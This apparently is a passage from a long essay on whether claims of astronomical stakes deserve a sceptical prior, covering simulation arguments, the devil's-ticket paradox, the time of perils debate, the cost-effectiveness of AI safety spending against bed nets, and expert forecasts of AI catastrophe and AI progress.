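| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | about 10<sup>6</sup> |

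Once N is much larger than a million, making the future bigger hardly changes the result, because the number of simulated Earths grows just as fast. The expected stakes can never exceed 1/F. Tomasik notes that this limit has much the same effect as the leverage penalty, but follows from a claim about what advanced civilisations would do with their computers.

Two more estimates complete the comparison. Tomasik guesses that each unit of future life matters 10,000 times as much as a unit of present life, because some simulated minds may have vastly more intense experiences. He also guesses that the future is a thousand times harder to influence, because we can't easily tell which actions will help and later generations may undo them. Multiplying these by the limit of a million gives:

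10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup>

Tomasik still estimates that work aimed at the far future is about ten million times as valuable as work aimed at the present, but puts little trust in the figure. If civilisations used a tenth of their computing for simulations like ours instead of a millionth, the advantage would fall to a factor of 100. If they used none, the advantage would again grow without limit with the size of the future.

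Nobody can rule out that last possibility, and it seems to restore the enormous stakes. Suppose someone gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of 20 per cent, roughly the figure that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom. They still have an 80 per cent chance of being on the real Earth, so their expected influence falls by only a fifth, however large the future is.

Tomasik answers that a person should count the effects of every copy of themselves who reasons identically and so makes the same choice. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that a vast number of simulated copies exist, relieving suffering today also has a vast number of expected effects. The short-term benefits therefore grow with the size of the future, and the ratio of long-term to short-term benefits stays limited. A person who counts only their own effects has no such reason to accept this limit.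 For them, the simulation argument supports a modest discount that doesn't grow with the size of the stakes claimed.

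## What justifies starting from so low a probability?

A listener who doubts claims in proportion to their size must give a promise of 10<sup>20</sup> lives a prior of about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Few people are that certain of anything else without evidence. Defenders of the sceptical prior argue from past experience, from the number of people who can have great influence, or from the problems with making decisions without such a prior.

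### Experience, counting and convenience

Karnofsky based his prior on life experience, in which hardly any use of money does vastly more good than the average. The philosopher David Thorstad argues along similar lines in *The scope of longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are one of the main measures, or the main one, of how good our options are. Thorstad thinks that most actions have no large, lasting effect, so the probability of a long-term effect usually falls quickly as the effect gets bigger. For example, if the probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than 50 lives is below one in a million, and astronomical effects add almost nothing to the expected value. He doesn't claim that a bell curve is always the right model.

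Experience can show that such effects are rare, but not that they are as rare as 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Suppose someone has followed a million projects, none of which changed the long-run future. They can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in a million such projects change it, but they can't tell from this record whether the true rate is 1 in a billion or 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

Experience sometimes supports a large claim too. Thorstad accepts that the American survey of large asteroids, which cost $70 million, may have done more good through the far future than any rival programme could have done in the near term. He puts its cost at $7 per expected future life saved if 10<sup>13</sup> people are yet to live. That figure leaves out the 1 in 6,000 chance per century of an impact, and including it raises the cost to about $42,000, more than aid charities spend to save a life. If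 the future is a few hundred times larger, the survey still saves lives for much less than those charities do.

Unlike an argument from the record of past projects, Hanson's counting argument gives a prior of about 1/N for any number N, however large. But it relies on reasoning as if one were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live, and the evidence that we live early offsets most of the penalty this prior puts on large numbers.

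One argument for a low prior is that if credence doesn't fall steeply enough as the claimed stakes grow, whoever names the largest number controls the listener's choices, and expected values may not converge. A prior that falls as 1/N<sup>2</sup> would prevent this, but so would one that falls as 1/N<sup>3</sup> or one that drops to zero beyond a trillion lives. The need for manageable decisions therefore can't establish how steep the prior should be or whether it is accurate.

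### The devil's tickets

Another option is to leave beliefs alone and change the rule for making decisions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every such rule has a serious drawback. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving ten years. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value.

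| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each swap looks worth accepting, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

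Under a reckless theory, a large enough finite prize always justifies giving up a sure benefit, however good the benefit and however tiny the chance of the prize. For example, someone who maximises their expected years of life would give up 100 certain years for a one in a trillion chance of living more than 100 trillion years.

Under a timid theory, a slight fall in the probability of a prize can outweigh any increase in its size. Suppose that ten billion happy years of life are almost as good as any longer life could be. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of getting them would then refuse to trade it for an 89.9 per cent chance of a longer happy life, no matter how much longer.

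Someone with non-transitive preferences can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. They might think each of the devil's tickets better than the one before, but still prefer the first ticket to the last. If the devil offered them the first ticket back, they would take it and could begin the series again.

Like the story, the proof starts with any sure benefit. Unless the theory is timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability, so a long enough chain of improvements can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If preferences are transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure benefit, which makes the theory reckless.

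Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to accept in less exotic cases too. Suppose one option gives you ten billion happy years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. A second option gives you 10<sup>80</sup> happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Someone who thinks that ten billion happy years are nearly as good as life can get may choose the first option just to avoid the extra second. An upper limit on value also makes the value of good deeds depend on events that nobody can influence. If enough went well in remote galaxies long ago, total value might already be so close to the limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly matter.

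A reckless person has a different problem, because they think any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have almost ruled out creating infinite value, but could use their resources to build an extremely good society. If they were reckless, they would probably use nearly everything to look for the infinite reward, and keep looking even as they became more confident that they would fail.

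The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) by arguing that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, without being irrational, just as people did without it for most of history. That would excuse someone who accepts the first few swaps and then stops. But it doesn't help them decide when to stop, which a donor faced with an astronomical claim needs to know.

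### What a sceptical prior changes

The person on the deathbed could doubt the devil. If their trust in a promise falls tenfold whenever the promised years rise tenfold, the first swap replaces one certain year with an expected 10 × 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.999 years, so they keep God's ticket.

This avoids the bad outcome but doesn't refute the theorem, which takes the probabilities as given. Suppose the devil lets the person inspect the machine that decides whether each ticket works, and they confirm that its odds are as he described. They no longer have a reason to discount the larger prizes, and every swap looks worthwhile again. Any theory they use to rank the gambles must still be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

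In practice, long shots at vast prizes don't come with guaranteed odds. People who argue for them often say only that an enormous benefit can't be ruled out, and a sceptical prior is a good defence against that argument. Someone with such a prior can still take long shots for which they have evidence. In a close election with N voters, for example, the chance of casting the deciding vote may be around 1/N, and the result affects about N people. A voter can estimate that chance from polls and past results, and may reasonably decide that voting is worth an hour.

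Infinite rewards are harder to handle. If the sceptic's credence falls in proportion to N, an infinite N gets a probability of zero. No evidence could then persuade the sceptic that an infinite reward was possible, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. But if the sceptic gives an infinite reward any probability above zero, and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be, that reward outweighs every finite consideration.

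Doubt about which theory of value is right can also bring recklessness back. Suppose someone divides their credence among several theories and handles this uncertainty as they would handle uncertainty about the weather, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that, on fairly weak assumptions, this person's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory:

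u = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>

If one of these utilities has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even a small credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

### The charge of dogmatism

Critics call the sceptical prior dogmatic. They think people should first work out what to believe and only then decide what to do. Someone who lowers the probability to avoid having to pay the mugger has done this in the wrong order. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal did this when he changed his formula.

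One reply is that everybody already accepts a basic assumption for practical reasons. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely beforehand, 99 heads followed by another head is as probable as 99 heads followed by a tail. The chance of a head on the next toss would still be a half, and nobody could learn from experience. To learn, people have to start by favouring some patterns over others, as Occam's razor does by preferring simpler hypotheses.

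Justifying Occam's razor by its past success assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is the thing in doubt. People accept the razor because they couldn't make sensible decisions without it. Perhaps they can accept a prior against enormous influence for the same reason.

The trouble with this reply is that rival biases would be just as useful. Consider the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 99 times and tails ever after. Someone could give this hypothesis a very high prior, prefer simple hypotheses in every other case, and still learn about everything else, so usefulness in general can't show that they are wrong. Similarly, priors that fall as 1/N<sup>2</sup> and 1/N<sup>3</sup> both keep claims of ever-larger stakes from dominating decisions, although the two priors can differ by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> for a claim of 10<sup>20</sup> lives.

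The comparison is weak in other ways too. People need some preference among patterns to learn anything, but they need a sceptical prior only when the numbers are enormous. Even then, they could avoid trouble by limiting how much they value any outcome or by refusing muggers as a policy. Also, the person with the odd belief about the coin finds out on the hundredth toss that they were wrong, while nobody has a comparable way to test a prior for claims of 10<sup>20</sup> lives.

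A better reply questions whether beliefs and decisions are so separate. On an account of probability that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, someone who thinks A more likely than B would rather have a prize depend on A than on B. A prior is then partly a description of how a person will choose, so it seems less strange to consider choices when adopting one. But the prior has to describe all of that person's choices. In Mennen's example of the merger tip, most people would bet on the mugger's word at odds far shorter than the leverage penalty allows, so they can't claim to hold a different belief when the mugger asks for money.

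### Arguments that might be wrong

Extreme confidence is also suspect because arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

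P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also describe a flaw in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying planets. Experts missed the flaw until the collider had run for five years, when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their own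 planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed. The corrected risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance of an error in the physics behind that figure must be many orders of magnitude higher, so the figure is almost no guide to the remaining risk. That risk depends on how likely a disaster would be if the physics were wrong, which hardly anyone can estimate.

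The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell extends this reasoning to the size of the future in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). He argues that a 1 per cent credence in a model with enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous, even if the other 99 per cent goes to models with low stakes. For example, a 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>16</sup> future people adds 10<sup>14</sup> to the expected number. Someone who wants to dismiss high stakes therefore has to show that they are vanishingly unlikely, not just improbable. Chappell allows one exception, where equal and opposite stakes cancel them out.

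Chappell's reasoning is also a problem for the sceptical prior. Suppose a listener is 99 per cent confident in the leverage penalty, and gives 1 per cent to a rival prior on which a stranger has a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance of being honest, however much he promises. If he promises 10<sup>30</sup> lives, the leverage penalty contributes about one expected life and the rival contributes 10<sup>16</sup>. To keep the discount, the listener has to be almost certain that every such rival is wrong.

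Chappell doesn't want to pay muggers either, and says in a footnote that people may give a claim vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves that. The rule therefore applies only to models that are already credible. Ord and colleagues make a similar exception. They concede that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but since there is no plausible way for this to happen, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so.

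### The time of perils hypothesis

Chappell's main example of a credible model with high stakes is the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that today's high risk of extinction will soon pass. Thorstad had questioned it in an earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*. As Harris explains in a summary for the Global Priorities Institute, the paper challenges the view that making extinction slightly less likely is by far the best use of our resources.

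The hypothesis matters so much because cutting this century's extinction risk is worth little if the risk is constant, whether high or low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century. If humanity survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, including this one. Cutting this century's risk to 19 per cent then adds a hundredth of five centuries, or about five years. If the risk is only 1 per cent in every century, the average rises to a hundred centuries. Cutting this century's risk by the same proportion, a twentieth, again adds about five years. But if the risk is 20 per cent this century and one in a million per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk to 19 per cent adds about 10,000 centuries.

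Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell objected that this isn't enough, because even a 1 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true would make the expected stakes high. Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 post on his blog Reflective Altruism, that the versions of the hypothesis with the highest stakes combine several strong claims. The risk must be very high now, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century. It must fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Estimates of the stakes usually also assume large growth in population and welfare.

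Thorstad doesn't think it is obvious that all this together deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10<sup>−15</sup>. People can invent countless strong claims about the far future, and since these claims exclude one another, most must have tiny probabilities. His example is the "time of carols", in which someone ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would put its probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. He argues that a strong claim should start with a tiny probability and keep it until someone gives good reasons to raise it.

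This reasoning shows that most strong claims are improbable, but not that the time of perils hypothesis is one of the most improbable. David Mathers, commenting on the post, noted that the carols scenario is far more specific, while extinction risk could fall in many ways. Mathers also thought that people will probably always want to avoid extinction, and so may work to keep the risk low. Nobody has a comparable reason to bring about endless carols.

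### Multiplying the doubts

How much a chain of doubts reduces the stakes depends on the probabilities involved. Suppose a billion-dollar programme would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest as a lower bound for well-targeted work on AI. The table assigns each further assumption an invented but fairly sceptical probability, given that those above it hold. For simplicity, the programme is worth nothing if any assumption fails.

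| Assumption | Chance | Expected lives if the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> people | Expected lives if it could hold 10<sup>52</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 | given | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>47</sup> |
| The risk is high this century | 1 in 2 | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| It falls within a few centuries | 1 in 5 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>46</sup> |
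| It falls at least ten-thousandfold | 1 in 10 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| It stays low for long enough | 1 in 10 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> |
| The population reaches the stated size | 1 in 10 | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The last five assumptions all hold with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A billion dollars spent on aid at $1,000 a life would save a million people. With 10<sup>16</sup> possible people, the programme would save 10 million expected lives, making it ten times better than aid. If the last three assumptions each had a 1 in 100 chance of holding instead of 1 in 10, the programme would save only 10,000 expected lives, and aid would be a hundred times better.

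These assumptions are not independent. If people settled in places too far apart for one disaster to reach them all, that one change might make the risk fall, make the fall large and keep the risk low. Raising the chances of a ten-thousandfold fall and of lasting safety from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 each would give a joint probability of 1 in 400.

Thorstad calls his approach "shedding zeroes". He doubts that any single objection defeats longtermism, but thinks a series of them might, because each removes some orders of magnitude from the expected benefit. He develops this strategy in *Beyond longtermism*, a book still in manuscript in December 2025. He argues that longtermists repeatedly appeal to small probabilities, and that each appeal reduces their advantage. They do this for the time of perils, the size of the population, the view that one should accept long odds, and the view that no competing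 moral duty outweighs the benefit to future people.

In the example with 10<sup>16</sup> people, the programme's advantage over aid is only one order of magnitude. That advantage disappears if there is a 1 in 10 chance that one should accept such long odds at all, and a 1 in 10 chance that no competing duty overrides the benefit. The chance that the programme makes the difference is also only one in a billion, which is below the cut-offs of about 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> that Thorstad attributes to Condorcet and Borel, though still above the 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> that the philosopher Bradley Monton uses.

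Reducing the estimate by factors of ten works much less well if 10<sup>52</sup> people are possible. The programme would still save 10<sup>43</sup> expected lives, and bringing that down to a million would take another 37 factors of ten, far more than ordinary doubts about risk and population provide. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this objection in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He argues that if the probability falls in proportion to the size of the future, we must be extremely confident that the future won't be very large. Thorstad could answer that extreme confidence is normal when strong claims lack good evidence, but then the disagreement is again about the prior. Karnofsky's point that aid also affects the future would narrow the gap between aid and the programme without requiring such confidence.

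### Who has to make the case?

Thorstad wants longtermists to give direct arguments for claims like the time of perils hypothesis before assigning them more than a trivial probability. Chappell, replying in the comments on Thorstad's post, calls this "stacking the deck". Reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and neither side can treat its own prior as the default. Chappell thinks anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument. Chappell also finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, especially the apparent assumption that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years, and thinks Carl Shulman has made a reasonable case for lasting safety if humanity survives the next few centuries.

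Chappell also complained that Thorstad had misread the original post, which used 1 per cent as an illustration and didn't try to persuade anyone who thought the true figure negligible. Thorstad replied that his academic papers let readers choose their own probabilities because the arguments in them don't justify a particular figure. He added that most of his readers find longtermist claims even less plausible than he does. Mathers suspected that most people would say they had no idea, beyond thinking the time of perils hypothesis quite unlikely. Someone with no idea has no basis for choosing either 1 per cent or 10<sup>−15</sup>.

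It isn't clear which side is more confident. Commenting on Chappell's post, Toby Crisford imagined one person who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10 per cent chance and another who gives it 10<sup>−20</sup>. The first may have to give a minute probability that humanity goes extinct in some distant century, having survived until then, while the second can say 1 in 1,000, even though 10<sup>−20</sup> sounds wildly overconfident. For example, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the fiftieth century and halves every century after that, it is about 10<sup>−18</sup> by the hundredth.

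Crisford withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk doesn't have to fall so fast. If the chance of extinction in the Nth century is 1/N, given that humanity reaches it, the chance of lasting at least N centuries is also about 1/N. The expected length of the future is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … centuries, which grows without limit even though no century has to be implausibly safe. But the sum grows so slowly that if humanity can last at most a billion years, it comes to only about 17 centuries. The expected stakes are then astronomical only if later centuries hold vastly more people than ours or the risk falls faster than 1/N.

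## Is the discount a fair reply to arguments about AI?

The case for spending heavily on AI safety for the sake of the far future depends on four claims: advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, the future could hold a vast number of people, averting the catastrophe would secure that future, and a particular effort would change the odds. Someone who replies that such numbers are too big to believe could be doubting any of the four, and a discount for size is a much stronger objection to some than to others.

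The discount gives little reason to think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Engineers estimating the probability that a dam will burst don't lower it because a city might one day stand in the valley. Yudkowsky similarly holds that high stakes do not imply a low probability. The number of people a disaster would kill does bear on its probability, because big disasters are rarer than small ones. But an AI catastrophe could kill at most the about 8 billion people now alive, however many might have lived later.

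It is also hard to justify doubting that the future will be vast only because of its size. A rule against believing in large populations would resemble the rule that led astronomers to doubt that other galaxies existed. The self-sampling assumption does count against a vast future, because it makes our early position in one surprising, but the self-indication assumption cancels that effect.

The claim about securing the future becomes more demanding as the future gets longer, because humanity has to stay safe throughout. Thorstad and Chappell disagreed about how much credence this claim deserves. The leverage penalty applies most directly to the claim that one effort changes the odds. If Yudkowsky's 226 bits of evidence that we live early offset most of that penalty, the remaining doubt is mainly about whether the effort would work.

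### A billion dollars for a 1 in 100,000 chance

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) suggests a lower bound for work on AI that also implies a cost per life. In Harris's summary, spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI (making it act as people intend) has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The table assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that preventing it would save everyone counted in each row.

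| People counted | Number | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans now alive | 340 million | 3,400 | $294,000 |
| Everyone now alive | 8 billion | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Future people, on cautious assumptions | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | $1 |
| Future people, if humanity settles part of the galaxy | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | one ten-billionth of a dollar |

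The third row supposes a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people in each century.

GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria, a more recent figure than the $1,000 Kaas used. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people, which makes nets two and a half times as cost-effective as the AI programme if only people now alive count. The two would be equal if the programme's chance of success were 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell those two probabilities apart.

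The programme would match the nets after being discounted by a factor of 50 trillion if there are 10<sup>24</sup> future people, or by a factor of 5,000 if there are 10<sup>14</sup>. A listener who rejects the last two rows because of their size still has to consider the first two, which contain no astronomical numbers.

Hanson's counting argument provides a rough check on the 1 in 100,000 figure. The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so $1 billion is slightly less than a 100,000th of annual output. If one year's spending settled humanity's fate and every dollar had equal influence, $1 billion would have about the influence that Greaves and MacAskill suggest. It could have less if the decisive period lasts for decades, which would spread the influence over more money, or none if no spending can affect the outcome. But most spending has nothing to do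 with AI safety, so money aimed at the problem could easily matter more than average. The figure may be wrong, but it doesn't require one donor to have an implausibly large share of influence.

### The case from people now alive

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley think governments should base their policies on the narrower count. They argue that longtermism should not guide a democracy, because it would justify reducing the risk of catastrophe even if that required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing this risk than they do. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would. They recommend that the United States spend about $400 billion, or 2 per cent of a year's national income.

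Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and the US government uses a figure of roughly $10 million. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill used this value to estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. With 340 million Americans, the total is $3.4 trillion, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

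The same method values the billion-dollar programme at $34 billion, because it would save an expected 3,400 American lives. The programme would therefore pass the test unless its chance of success was below about 1 in 3.4 million. Its benefits could be overestimated 34-fold before the costs outweighed them. That is more than the exaggeration found in medical trials and nudges, but less than the worst estimate of the error in the deworming figure.

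This conclusion is consistent with the result for bed nets. A donor who values everyone equally might prefer nets at $5,000 per life saved, while a government protecting its own citizens might be willing to pay $294,000. The government would still need evidence that the programme could reduce the risk at all, because multiplying a guess of 1 in 100,000 by an official value of life doesn't make the guess more reliable.

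### How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

Some of the most recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute described two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

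| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, only one and a half times the chance of one from AI.

These experts already think larger disasters are less likely. They gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The probability falls to between 1 and 5 per cent for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people, or 16 million times as many as 50. It therefore falls by roughly 30 to 45 per cent for each tenfold rise in deaths, which is an exponent of 0.15 to 0.25 in the power rule. This is close to the exponent in the Lofoten survey and far below the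 exponent of 1 that would cancel out the size of the stakes.

The comparison is approximate, because the smaller event can qualify on financial damage alone and its probability isn't tied to either scenario. But anyone who lowers the experts' 5 per cent further because the catastrophe is so large risks making the double correction Kaas warned about.

The median superforecaster put the chance of the smaller event even higher, at 70 per cent, while the public put it at 35 per cent. Public doubt about AI disasters therefore extends to claims with less than astronomical stakes.

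Older estimates varied more. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2 per cent, and experts put it at about 12 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all of them experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

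A 2023 survey asked AI researchers to estimate the chance of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the median answer was 5 per cent, while a minority's very high figures raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey's own report, found that, depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the group that ran the survey, says that four versions of the question produced similar medians, three of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent.

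Self-selection can produce much higher figures. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of around 50 per cent, although the researchers who questioned them caution that they also worded the question differently and asked it more than two years after the 2023 survey.

The next table shows what share of the risk the billion-dollar programme would have to remove to reduce it by 1 in 100,000. It uses only estimates of extinction or something similarly permanent, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population.

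| Who gave the estimate | Probability of catastrophe | Share that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the adversarial project | 0.12% | 1 in 120 |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Concerned experts in the adversarial project | 20% | 1 in 20,000 |

A sceptic could reasonably doubt that $1 billion would remove nearly 1 per cent of the whole problem. For someone who accepts the 20 per cent estimate, it would only have to remove a twenty-thousandth. The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of about 170. That difference matters a great deal when comparing AI safety with bed nets if only people now alive are counted, but it is small next to the factor of more than 100 trillion between 8 billion people and 10<sup>24</sup>.

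### Do these probabilities have a basis?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities rather than the stakes, holding that nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on the risk of extinction from AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they defend their view of AI as a normal technology, adding that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI, or a well-tested theory of what such systems would do. By contrast, an insurer can count past house fires, and an astronomer can calculate how often large asteroids strike. Nobody can check whether a person who says 5 per cent is better at judging extinction risks than one who says 0.1 per cent, either. Averaging many such answers shows what people believe but adds no evidence about the risk itself.

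The published figures are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates that range from practically zero to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent. It warns that many experts give no date, and that some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of control.

This criticism weakens a confident estimate of one in a billion as much as it weakens a confident 10 per cent. To reject the billion-dollar programme on the US government's usual valuation, one would need grounds for thinking that its chance of success is below 1 in 3.4 million, and saying that nobody knows doesn't provide them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord gives a related warning against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

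The critics can fairly answer that ignorance doesn't justify paying for protection against every imaginable danger, or people would have to guard against the possibility that dropping a pencil causes a catastrophe. Anyone arguing for spending on AI safety therefore needs a plausible account of how AI would cause harm and how the spending would prevent it. Researchers can look for evidence of both in the behaviour of existing systems, without settling on a probability of extinction.

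### The record of AI forecasts

Many people suspect that claims about AI are exaggerated, because enthusiasts have exaggerated before. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for a grant-maker, the Open Philanthropy Project, partly because he kept coming across this argument. More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

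| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
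| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. On mathematics, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These problems are a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. By Todd's count, AI solved one in September 2026.

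The finding that others were too cautious suits Todd, who had argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030. Other scorers found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right. The median for a test of simple computer tasks was 60 per cent, against an actual 72.6, and the median for a hacking test was 20 points too low. All three were underestimates, though the first error was trivial.

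A survey of longer-range predictions supports Todd's view of the direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In the nine months to spring 2026, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

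Discounting the boldest claims about what AI will soon be able to do would recently have made most people's forecasts worse. The opposite was true of claims about medical treatments and nudges. One likely reason is that researchers select a surprising trial result from many noisy ones, whereas an AI forecast often extends a trend that anyone can measure. Todd attributes some early forecasting errors to doubt about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would continue.

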